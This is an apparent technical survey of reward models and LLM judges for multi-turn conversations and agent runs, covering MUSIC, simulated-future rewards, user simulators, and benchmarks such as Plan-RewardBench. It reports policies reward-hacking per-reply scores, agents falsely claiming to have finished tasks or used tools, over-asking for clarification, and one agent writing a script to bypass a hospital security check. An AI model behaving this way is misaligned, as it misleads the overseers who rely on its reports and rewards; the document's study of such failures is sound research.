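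Scoring the last reply is still reasonable when a developer only wants to choose the next reply, or when the final reply is what matters. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, grades only the final reply. Its developers also tried crediting criteria that the model met at any turn. This counted another 13.5% of criteria as met and lowered agreement with clinicians from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. But the clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so the result doesn't show that the final reply is the right thing to grade.

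The pesto recipe lowers the average only if the reward model considers the allergy when scoring the second reply. Averaging also dilutes serious mistakes. With ten replies instead of four, the pesto would lower the average by only 0.6 points, to 7.4, and the conversation would still score higher than a safe one whose replies all score 7. If the assistant later withdrew the recipe, the average would still count the mistake in full.

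A policy can also learn to exploit an average of per-reply scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to counsel simulated patients, with up to four replies per conversation. A scalar reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores. This average kept rising during training, while quality on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. The policy had learned habits such as asking several questions in one reply. Including the policy's earlier replies in the reward model's input didn't prevent this exploitation.

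Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. In a version of the experiment that rewarded single replies, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but the policy mostly developed new ones. It worked better to have a language model look for suspicious habits during training and a judge deduct points for them. With these penalties, quality stayed high in the multi-turn experiment as well.

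Training a reward model on each reply also requires labels for each reply, and people may not agree on them. When clinicians labelled the same conversations turn by turn for *DistressBench*, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of about 0.03), compared with a kappa of 0.64 for the final reply.

A reward model that scores the whole conversation can let one dangerous suggestion decide the score, or take into account that the assistant corrected it. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), policies trained on preferences between whole conversations significantly outperformed policies trained on single turns. Gemini Ultra supplied those preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the same conversations.

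Results based on human labels are less favourable. For *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Reward models captured people's preferences better when trained on labels for single turns than on labels for whole conversations. LLM judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. In a separate pairwise test, however, five models averaged between 50% and 55% at both levels, which is too close to chance to show which level is harder. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

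A sensible way to rank finished conversations is to score each conversation as a whole and separately check each reply against the constraints that apply at that point. With the separate checks, the developer can also see which reply went wrong, which isn't possible from a single score.

### How MUSIC builds pairs that differ over several turns

To learn to compare whole conversations, a reward model needs training pairs that differ in more than the last reply. Li and colleagues created such pairs without human labels. Their method, MUSIC (December 2025), uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate both the user and the assistant:

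1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset and keep a random number of its opening exchanges.
2. Make two copies of this opening, one for the chosen conversation and one for the rejected one.
3. In each copy, have the simulated user read the conversation so far and write the next message.
4. In the chosen copy, have the simulated assistant answer that message.
5. In the rejected copy, tell the assistant to make up a closely related but different request, and to answer that one well.
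6. Add the user's message and the assistant's reply to each copy, and discard the made-up request.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for up to five exchanges.

Suppose the simulated user asks for a main course that is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. In the rejected copy, the assistant might instead answer a request for a vegetarian main course, so the allergy question is followed by a good vegetarian recipe, possibly with walnuts. Because the reply is well written, the reward model can't reject it on style and has to compare it with the question.

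Li and colleagues added about 31,000 MUSIC pairs to about 73,000 pairs they had kept from the public Skywork collection. They trained Gemma 2 9B on the combined set with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a baseline on the Skywork pairs alone.

The MUSIC pairs are poorly suited to teaching consistency across turns. The method degrades every simulated reply in the rejected conversation, including the last, so a reward model could label most pairs correctly from the final exchange alone. The planted fault is also usually visible within one exchange, because the reply doesn't quite answer the preceding question. The pairs therefore give little direct practice at noticing, for example, that the fifth reply contradicts the second. A developer could add pairs like the two dinner conversations, in which the fault lies in the middle and the last replies are equally good.

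### Testing the MUSIC reward model

Li and colleagues tested both reward models with best-of-N in simulated conversations. They took 1,000 opening prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the user and Gemma 2 9B as the assistant. At each of three turns, the assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, the reward model picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged which reward model had produced the better conversation, reading each pair in both orders.

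The MUSIC model won more often than the baseline on both sets of prompts, and its lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations guided by either reward model clearly beat those in which the assistant gave its most likely reply. The paper gives the win rates only in a chart.

Accuracy on the short inputs of RewardBench also improved slightly:

| RewardBench category | Baseline (%) | With MUSIC pairs (%) |
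|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Difficult chat | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |

Li and colleagues suggest that practice on coherent conversations may have helped with reasoning. The training schedule could also explain part of the gain. Both models trained on 2,500 batches of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs in total, so the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times. The paper recommends fewer than two passes to limit overfitting. A second baseline with 31,000 extra single-turn pairs would help separate the benefit of multi-turn pairs from the benefit of more data.

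Another limit of the best-of-N test is that the reward model never had to compare two different conversations, because the candidates at each turn shared a history. The test shows that MUSIC pairs helped the model pick replies that led to better conversations, which is useful but less than the method is meant to achieve.

The test conversations were also only three turns long because the reward model and the assistant had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about constraints that the assistant breaks after twenty turns.

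Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the training pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the results. If Gemini is biased towards a certain tone or level of detail, the reward model could learn this bias from the training pairs, and Gemini would then give higher scores to replies that reflect it. Human judges, or a judge from another model family, would reduce this risk.

### How well reward models compare whole conversations

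A more direct test is to have reward models rank finished conversations. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (April 2025), using 20 tasks from MT-Bench, each with two linked user messages. Llama 2 7B produced 256 conversations per task, and GPT-4 scored each one from 1 to 10. The first replies differed, so the reward models had to compare conversations with different histories.

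Their measure, RETA, shows how much better the conversations that a reward model ranks highest are than the average one. For the top quarter, it is:

`RETA = average quality of the top-ranked quarter / average quality of all conversations`

If all conversations average 6.0 and the top-ranked quarter averages 6.3, RETA is 1.05. Ranking at random gives 1.

Several reward models did no better than random on these conversations, and some did worse. Starling-7B did best. Averaging the scores of three reward models didn't help, although it had seemed promising on single replies.

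These results cover only older reward models, all available by early 2025 and none with more than 7 billion parameters. The sample of twenty tasks is also small, and GPT-4 was told to give moderately more weight to the second reply. MT-Bench includes mathematics and reasoning, so some reward models may have failed because the tasks were hard rather than because they had two turns.

Newer general models vary widely as judges of conversations. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of conversations about the same documents. The worse conversation in each pair has a flaw in one exchange, such as contradicting an earlier reply or forgetting an instruction. In the better conversation, the user creates the same kind of difficulty and the assistant handles it well, so a judge can't tell which conversation is better from the user's questions alone. To get credit,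 a judge must name the better conversation, the flawed exchange and the type of flaw.

The benchmark rates 21 judges on the Elo scale used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,510 and the weakest judge scored 762. By these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be right about 93% of the time on a pair that Opus 4.7 would get right half the time. None of four rewritten prompts raised Opus 4.7 to the level of the older Opus 4.6, and Tang and colleagues recommend changing the judge before working on the prompt.

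The model that writes the test pairs also affects the ranking. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. This is another reason to repeat the MUSIC test with a different judge.

Pairs like these could also train a reward model if the developer first removes unreliable labels. When people checked a sample of 120 pairs, they found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the pairs that were hardest for judges. A small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as high as one trained on the easier 60%.

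Few studies directly measure accuracy by turn number. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports nearly constant accuracy across turns, but only for pairs of replies that share a history. For InterMT, Chen and colleagues trained reward models on the first few turns of conversations and tested them on later ones. Training on more turns improved accuracy on later turns, but the benefit was smaller for turns further from those used in training. Neither result shows how accuracy at comparing whole conversations changes with their length, for example from three turns to thirty.

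### Separating the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests how earlier exchanges affect a policy's replies. Long conversations often contain harder requests, so the test keeps the request the same. It takes a single-turn request and puts up to seven related exchanges before it. Each user message makes sense by itself, so the final request means the same with or without the earlier ones. A judge then compares the policy's reply at the end of the conversation with its reply to the request alone. If the reply in the conversation wins less than half the time, the earlier exchanges have made the policy worse.

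A developer can adapt this method to a reward model by taking labelled pairs of replies to single prompts, adding the same related exchanges before both replies in each pair, and measuring accuracy with and without them. If accuracy is 85% on the prompts alone and 78% after seven exchanges, the added conversation accounts for the 7-point loss. People should check a sample of the longer versions, since an added exchange may change which reply is better.

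This test excludes cases in which an earlier message decides the answer, so it can't show whether a reward model takes the nut allergy into account. To test that, the developer can keep the two replies fixed and change the earlier message. Suppose people otherwise prefer the walnut pesto to the lemon pasta. A reward model that uses the conversation should score the pesto higher when nobody has an allergy, and the lemon pasta higher when the first message mentions the nut allergy. The developer can then add exchanges between the first message and the recipe to find how long the conversation can get before the allergy stops affecting which reply scores higher.

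## Conversations: rewarding a reply for what happens later

Suppose the user planning a dinner asks for a main course without mentioning that one guest has a nut allergy. The assistant can give a recipe for walnut pesto or ask whether any guest has an allergy. A reward model that is given the conversation only up to this reply may well score the question lower because it contains no recipe. Two turns later, though, the question has led to a dish that every guest can eat, while the pesto has to be replaced.

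Human raters have the same difficulty. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues that a rater can hardly judge such a question without seeing the user's answer and how the assistant uses it.

### Estimating a reply's long-term value

One solution is to score a reply by its long-term value, which is the expected score of the conversation that follows it:

`value(reply) = average over possible futures of score(history + reply + future)`

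Nobody knows the possible futures, so developers simulate some of them. MUSIC also simulates conversations, but it uses them to make training pairs. Here the simulation produces the reward itself:

1. Add the candidate reply to the conversation.
2. Have a language model play the user and write the next message. It usually knows the user's goal, which the policy doesn't.
3. Have the policy answer.
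4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k turns, or until the conversation ends.
5. Score the resulting conversation.
6. Simulate several futures this way and average their scores.

Suppose three futures that follow the allergy question score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, an average of 0.7. Three futures that follow the pesto recipe score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because the recipe suits only one of the three simulated users. Their average is 0.5, so the question gets the higher reward.

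But three futures are too few to be sure of this. The pesto scores vary so much that the standard error of the 0.2 difference is about 0.21. With 30 futures for each reply and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.07. Noisy estimates can still work for training, which averages over thousands of replies, but a developer who wants to pick the best reply in one conversation needs more futures.

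Scoring candidate replies by their possible futures takes much more compute than scoring them directly. For four candidates with three futures of two turns each, it requires 24 user messages, 24 further replies and 12 scores, instead of just four scores.

The reward model's task also becomes harder, because it has to compare conversations that diverged several messages ago, and training on pairs that differ only in the last reply doesn't teach it to do that.

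### Two early methods

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* introduced multi-turn preference optimization in 2024. The policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares them once they are finished. A second network learns to predict the comparison's result from each turn, which avoids simulating several continuations of every reply. In a test where the policy taught a simulated student, Gemini Ultra rated the resulting policy above one trained on single replies in 95% of comparisons when the policy had 3 billion parameters, and in 72% when it had 770 million.

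One of the baselines in that work labelled pairs of replies by continuing the conversation from each and comparing the endings. The resulting policy did no better than one trained on direct ratings of the replies, winning 48.5% of comparisons between the two. This is probably because the labels become outdated as the policy changes. For example, asking the user a question is worth little until the policy has learned to use the answer. Developers should therefore keep generating continuations with the current policy as it trains.

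Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, do this with a method called REFUEL. It picks a turn at random, samples two replies to the same history and plays both conversations to the end. The difference between the final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in value, and training adjusts the policy to match it:

`change in log-probability of reply 1 − change for reply 2 = η × (score 1 − score 2)`

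Here η sets how far each update moves the policy. If reply 1 scores 0.7, reply 2 scores 0.5 and η is 5, the target is 1.0, so the update should multiply the probability of reply 1 relative to reply 2 by about 2.7.

REFUEL differs from ordinary training in two ways: it rewards replies for the rest of the conversation, and it trains on histories that the current policy wrote. Gao and colleagues tested both changes on Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over five turns (%):

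| Histories in training | Reward for the last reply | Reward for the rest of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| From a dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| From the current policy | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Each change added about 2.5 points, a small gain for a test on 500 conversations, but each also helped when the team tried it with two other training algorithms.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied simulated futures to writing, coding and mathematics. They score each simulated conversation with:

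`score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity`

Task success is the final document's similarity to a reference article, the code's test results, or the correctness of the mathematical answer. The second term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user.

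In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete code. Scoring only task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring included two or three future turns, the question scored much higher.

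Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The share of coding problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. Document similarity (BLEU) rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement, while the absolute gains are only 1.8 to 4 points.

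In a study with 201 paid participants, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

This training also makes the model ask for clarification more often when it doesn't need to. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when necessary, the trained model makes the right choice more often than the original only when at least about a third of requests are ambiguous.

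In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulate several users who mean different things by the same request, and prefer the reply that leads to the right answer for the most users. If a question and a direct answer tie, they prefer the direct answer, which can discourage needless questions. Labeling replies this way improved the F1 of the final answers by 4–5% compared with labels based only on the conversation so far.

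### How far ahead to look

Wu and colleagues tried looking one, two and three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally worked better, but they recommend two turns as a balance between benefit and compute.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) also found that two turns worked best, this time for emotional support and because a third turn made training worse. Its simulated user has an emotional state and a cognitive state, which covers how the user understands the problem and plans to cope with it. The reward for a reply is the improvement in these states over the next few turns. The weight of each state depends on how agitated the user is, since a very upset user may not be ready for advice.

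A reward based only on the next turn can miss delayed effects, such as a comforting reply that makes the user receptive to advice later. When Bo and colleagues replaced the multi-turn reward with the change from one turn to the next, the average user-state score fell from 79.1 to 75.4. A reward that covers more turns captures more delayed effects, but it also depends on later replies and chance changes in the user's state, which makes it harder to tell how much the original reply contributed.

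This noise grows with each simulated turn. Suppose a reply improves the user's state by 2 points, and each turn adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is 3 after one turn and 6 after four, so detecting the same 2-point effect after four turns takes four times as many simulated futures. Looking two turns ahead therefore isn't always best, and a developer who can simulate more futures per reply may benefit from looking further.

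### Simulated users who differ from real ones

The rewards in all these methods depend on how the simulated user behaves. Bo and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on good replies and then trained it with simulated futures. The second stage added 5.6 points when they tested the policy on users like those in training, but only 1.7 points on simulated users whose needs shifted in different ways.

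Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect on real people. They trained copies of one assistant with the same judges and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. LLM judges scored the simulated conversations from 0 to 100, and 283 people chose between replies in live conversations:

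| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Wins over the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have rated the two trained assistants as equally good, although one was no better than the untrained assistant for real people. Testing with a simulator that the policy hasn't trained on is therefore an easy first check. Giving the role-playing user varied personas helped somewhat on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger model to play the user brought no significant gain.

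CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, yet people liked the resulting model. The two studies used different policies, rewards and simulators, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Training with a role-playing user can evidently produce a model people like, but a high score in simulation is only weak evidence that it has done so.

Simulated users are often too helpful. If the simulated dinner host volunteers the nut allergy after any reply, asking about it gains nothing. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measured this effect with an agent that used tools. In successful runs, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls when users disclosed too much, but received the same reward. Training on those runs would therefore reinforce asking less.

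Simulated users can also be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two policies, one trained with a simulator set to write nearly the same message each time and the other with a simulator set to vary its messages. The policy trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training but then got worse on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, while the other policy maintained its performance.

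Training an agent with a less informative user doesn't necessarily make it better at serving such users. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents that received only part of what the user said during training served less informative users no better than agents trained with fully informative users. The missing information was necessary for the task, and the agents recovered little of it by asking again.

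Fine-tuning a user simulator on real conversations is the best supported of these remedies, and the simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using separate LLM judges and took less than half the compute. The ratings are far from exact, though. The largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with reference ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from real conversations.

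### Policies that learn to please the reward model

Even a realistic simulated user doesn't correct a flawed reward model. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues (October 2026), the average score of the policy's replies kept rising after their quality began to fall, much as happens in training on single replies.

Some of the same habits developed in multi-turn training as in single-reply training, even though the reward model was better placed to penalise repetition. In single-reply training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, and a reward model can't detect that the policy uses it constantly when the earlier replies in the conversation aren't the policy's own. In multi-turn training, the reward model's input includes the policy's earlier replies, so it could have penalised the repetition.

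The remedy updates the reward as new habits appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their scores, and looks for undesirable habits among those that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every new output against the list:

`reward = reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered`

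A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled outputs trigger it. The penalties kept quality high in multi-turn training too, but Baldo and colleagues give exact figures only for single-reply training. There, quality late in training averaged 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without, but the reward model's average score was lower with penalties (0.92) than without (1.00).

In multi-turn training, each penalty counts only once per conversation, however many replies trigger it. After the first penalty, the policy can therefore repeat the habit in its remaining replies without losing more reward. Applying the penalty to every reply that triggers it would prevent this, but it would also punish habits that are harmless when they occur only twice.

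The penalties can cover only habits that the large model detects, so a developer still needs an independent measure of quality. The developer could have a different judge regularly score conversations with a different simulated user, and stop training when those scores fall while the reward keeps rising.

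## Agent runs: how well existing reward models and judges choose

Agent runs add tool calls and tool results to a conversation, and most reward models were trained on few examples of either. In the broadest test of choosing between two whole runs, the best existing models picked the better one about 70% of the time. Judges that decide whether a single run succeeded typically err by accepting a failed run that looks finished.

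### Pairs with confusable mistakes

The 70% figure comes from Plan-RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues released in April 2026. It contains 1,171 pairs, and both runs in a pair start from the same request and the same tools. Other benchmarks cover narrower judgements, such as single tool calls (FC-RewardBench) or one reply in its context (TRBench). Plan-RewardBench has four families of pairs:

| Family | Pairs | Most common fault in the rejected run |
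|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Redundant tool calls or an unfinished task |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeating a failed call unchanged |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Claiming to have used a tool without calling it |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helping with a harmful request |

Most of the faults are natural, but 30% of the runs were altered. In 22% of all runs, a language model reworded a good run to add one fault. In the other 8%, a program inserted the fault, for example by dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call.

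The panel of LLM judges scored the runs using separate criteria for each family. The pairs include near-misses, whose median scores differ by one point on the panel's five-point scale, and easier pairs with a larger gap. Another judge then compared the two runs in each pair directly, and Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs where it agreed with the panel. In the human check, the two people agreed most on safety (a kappa of 0.86) and least on planning (0.71).

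Some preferences are slight. In one pair, a parent asks whether to leave early for soccer practice because of a storm, but the agents' only tools search for wallpapers. Both agents wrongly offer to check the weather with "other tools". The panel rejected the one that also asked which weather website the parent preferred, since this implies that it can browse the web. A good judge could choose differently here, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

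### Similar averages, different strengths

Wang and colleagues tested 21 models. Accuracy (%) for some of them was:

| Model | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361) | Irrelevant tools (275) | Safety refusal (51) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (LLM judge) | 68.77 | 73.75 | 63.73 | 55.88 | 69.96 |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 65.03 | 69.78 | 66.91 | 58.53 | 69.21 |
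| Gemini 3 Flash (LLM judge) | 47.53 | 67.31 | 75.55 | 78.43 | 69.07 |
| GPT-5 (LLM judge) | 45.82 | 69.39 | 69.73 | 84.80 | 68.54 |
| Qwen3-4B (LLM judge) | 60.21 | 68.70 | 60.27 | 57.35 | 67.40 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 61.44 | 75.35 | 65.45 | 56.86 | 66.46 |
| RRM-32B (generative) | 62.10 | 67.15 | 61.15 | 60.30 | 66.45 |
| QRM-Gemma 27B (scalar) | 49.08 | 49.26 | 56.85 | 54.90 | 52.78 |

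The average gives equal weight to seven groups, four of them from the planning family, so the 51 safety pairs count as much as the 361 error-recovery pairs. Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, and ten of the 21 models fall between 67.4% and 70.0%, so the benchmark doesn't establish which of those ten is best.

The differences between families are much larger. GPT-5 had the highest score on safety refusals but one of the lowest on hard multi-turn planning, 45.82%, which is consistent with guessing. Its judgments may give less weight to efficiency than the panel's did. In one planning pair, the user asks the agent to add 5, 10 and 15, use the total in an equation, and then solve the equation again with a total of 50. The rejected agent needlessly adds the three numbers again before solving the new equation. Both agents answer correctly, and the rejected run lost a single point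 for the extra call. A judge that looks mainly at results would have little basis for choosing between them.

A developer should therefore choose a model by its score on the relevant family. GPT-5's average score doesn't show that it would be a poor choice for rewarding efficient plans and a good one for checking refusals.

### The drop above 32,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several models fall below 50%. The drop is steepest for LLM judges.

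No single run in the benchmark is that long. The longest input, including the list of tools and the user's messages, has 29,622 tokens. The length bins must therefore refer to the combined length of both runs, which is what a pairwise judge reads. A scalar model reads the runs one at a time, so its input never exceeds 29,622 tokens, even in the top bin.

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in the top bin, but its length statistics limit the number. In four of the seven groups, even the longest chosen run and the longest rejected run together stay below 22,000 tokens. The other three groups contain 592 pairs:

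| Group | Average length of both runs together | Longest chosen plus longest rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | 9,007 | 46,838 |
| Hard single-turn planning | 8,695 | 35,609 |
| Hard multi-turn planning | 13,077 | 34,147 |

Given these averages, at most about 170 pairs could exceed 32,000 tokens, and only if all the others had almost no text. The real number is probably far smaller. For a pair in either planning group to exceed that length, both runs would have to be longer than 14,000 tokens, which is several times the average for one group and more than twice the average for the other.

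The chart also shows an average across groups, so if one of the three groups supplied only two pairs, one wrong choice there would lower the average by 17 points. Scores below 50% could be due to chance in such a small sample, or to unreadable verdicts if those count as wrong. They can't be due to a preference for whichever run comes first, because Wang and colleagues average over both orders.

LLM judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, averaging 65.8% on runs of more than 30 turns and 60.2% on runs of one to five turns. Scalar models did worse on the longest runs, averaging 52.0% compared with 56.8% on the shortest. The mix of tasks changes with turn count, so these results don't show that longer runs are easier for LLM judges, but they do make a general collapse in the judges' performance on long runs unlikely.

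Joining two runs doubles the input. A developer can measure the effect by having the judge score each run separately and comparing its accuracy with that on joined runs. The benchmark provides no evidence about single runs of 50,000 tokens or more.

### Deciding whether a single run succeeded

To filter training data or reward a policy, a judge often has to decide whether a single run succeeded, with no other run for comparison. Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges on this task with their expert-labelled web runs, which came from agents built on four models. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%, so about 30 of every 100 runs it accepted were failures. Its precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in workplace software but only 63.0% on multi-step tasks in the same software.

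Such errors can also change which agent appears better. On one web benchmark, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which places the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead.

These models are now old, and so are most of those in *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team. It tests how well models judge desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or compressing an image. Seven agents produced its 272 runs, each shorter than 25 steps. People labelled 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures. (It also has labels for single steps.) The best of seven vision-language models, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9%.

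That doesn't make it a better judge than GPT-4o, because precision depends on how many of the runs are successes:

`precision = recall × s / [recall × s + false-alarm rate × (1 − s)]`

Here s is the share of runs that succeed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that the judge passes. GLM-4.5V accepted 77.0% of successes and 16.5% of failures. About half the desktop runs succeeded, which gives the reported precision of 83%. If only 27% had succeeded, roughly the rate experts found on the three web benchmarks with published rates, the same judge's precision would have been 63%. A developer who moves a judge to harder tasks should also expect lower precision, even if the judge is no worse at recognising failures.

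Accepting only unanimous verdicts can raise precision. The Tencent team had Qwen2.5-VL-32B judge each run once and GLM-4.5V judge it twice, with different prompts. When all three verdicts agreed, 89.8% of the accepted runs were successes and 93.3% of the rejected ones were failures. The published rates imply that the verdicts were split on about 94 of the 272 runs, which then received no final verdict. The unanimous runs may be the easy ones, so a policy trained only on them might get little practice on difficult tasks. The team didn't test this in training.

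Program checks are more accurate when they can read the state of the application. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge using the same checklists agreed with people on 95. The gap was much smaller on single checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%. Small errors add up because one wrong item can change the verdict on the task. If each task had three independent items, 92.2% accuracy per item would give 78% per task, close to the judge's actual 79%.

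Better design can also help. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that works in stages:

1. It writes a checklist from the task alone, before it reads the run, so that the criteria don't adapt to what the agent happened to do.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
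3. It scores the checklist with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims by the agent that the screen doesn't support.
4. It looks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

This judge passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two earlier judges passed at least 22% and 45%. The comparison favours the new judge because it used GPT-5.2, while the earlier ones used o4-mini and GPT-4o. But over 32 rounds of redesign, the new judge's agreement with people rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half the gain to better checklists.

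### What misleads judges

Judges sometimes believe an agent's mistaken account of its own work. Lù and colleagues found several such cases among GPT-4o's errors as a judge. In one, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge believed it. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge reported a purchase.

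Access to the evidence doesn't always prevent this kind of error. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an agent had moved 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and gave the run 0.99. When its prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run. A developer should therefore keep other models' opinions out of the judge's input, and could test the judge with the agent's explanations removed.

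**Needless tool calls.** Wang and colleagues found that judges often prefer an agent that makes a needless tool call over one that answers directly. Suppose a user asks the agent with the wallpaper tools for the capital of Peru. A judge may prefer a run that searches for wallpapers of Peru first, even though both runs give the same answer. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to make useless calls.

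In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) proposes a direct test for this preference. The developer pads a correct run with repeated steps, shows the judge both versions in both orders, and counts how often it picks the longer one. A judge that guesses at random would pick it about half the time. KC hasn't published any results for agent runs. On ordinary text replies with repeated sentences, a small Qwen judge picked the padded version in 3 of 40 judgements in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. These samples are too small to compare the languages reliably, and the results don't show how the judge would treat padded runs.

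Weak judges tend to reward an agent for smoothly completing the original plan even when the user has changed the request, according to Wang and colleagues. For example, a user asks to move a flight to Friday, then changes the day to Saturday after the agent has begun searching. One agent books a Friday seat without errors. Another searches again, runs into an error and finally books Saturday. A weak judge would tend to prefer the first. Asking the judge to list the user's current requirements before it reads the agent's actions might help.

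Judges often give credit for any retry, even one that can't work. In the rejected run of one error-recovery pair, an agent asks a drawing tool for an image and receives only a heading. It repeats the request exactly, with the same result, although another tool could have returned the picture as pixel data. In the chosen run, the agent reads an error message about a missing colour value, adds the value and succeeds. A program can catch exact repeats by comparing the arguments of consecutive calls, though a repeat is sensible if the first call failed because of a temporary fault.

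Wang and colleagues found that judges often overlook an agent's late violation when the earlier turns were helpful. In one pair of runs, a hospital worker gets an agent's help with faulty tablets and dashboards over a long conversation, then asks for a script to switch off a security check that requires a supervisor's badge. The chosen agent refuses and suggests requesting an emergency exception, while the rejected one writes the script. The two runs are identical up to that reply. Wang and colleagues also found that judges prefer refusals that cite a missing tool to refusals that explain why the request is unsafe.

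Judges can also be too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether agents had followed four policies that require interpretation. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found violations in 20%. The judge missed 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three quarters of its reports were wrong. Using its reports as a penalty in training would mostly punish acceptable behaviour.

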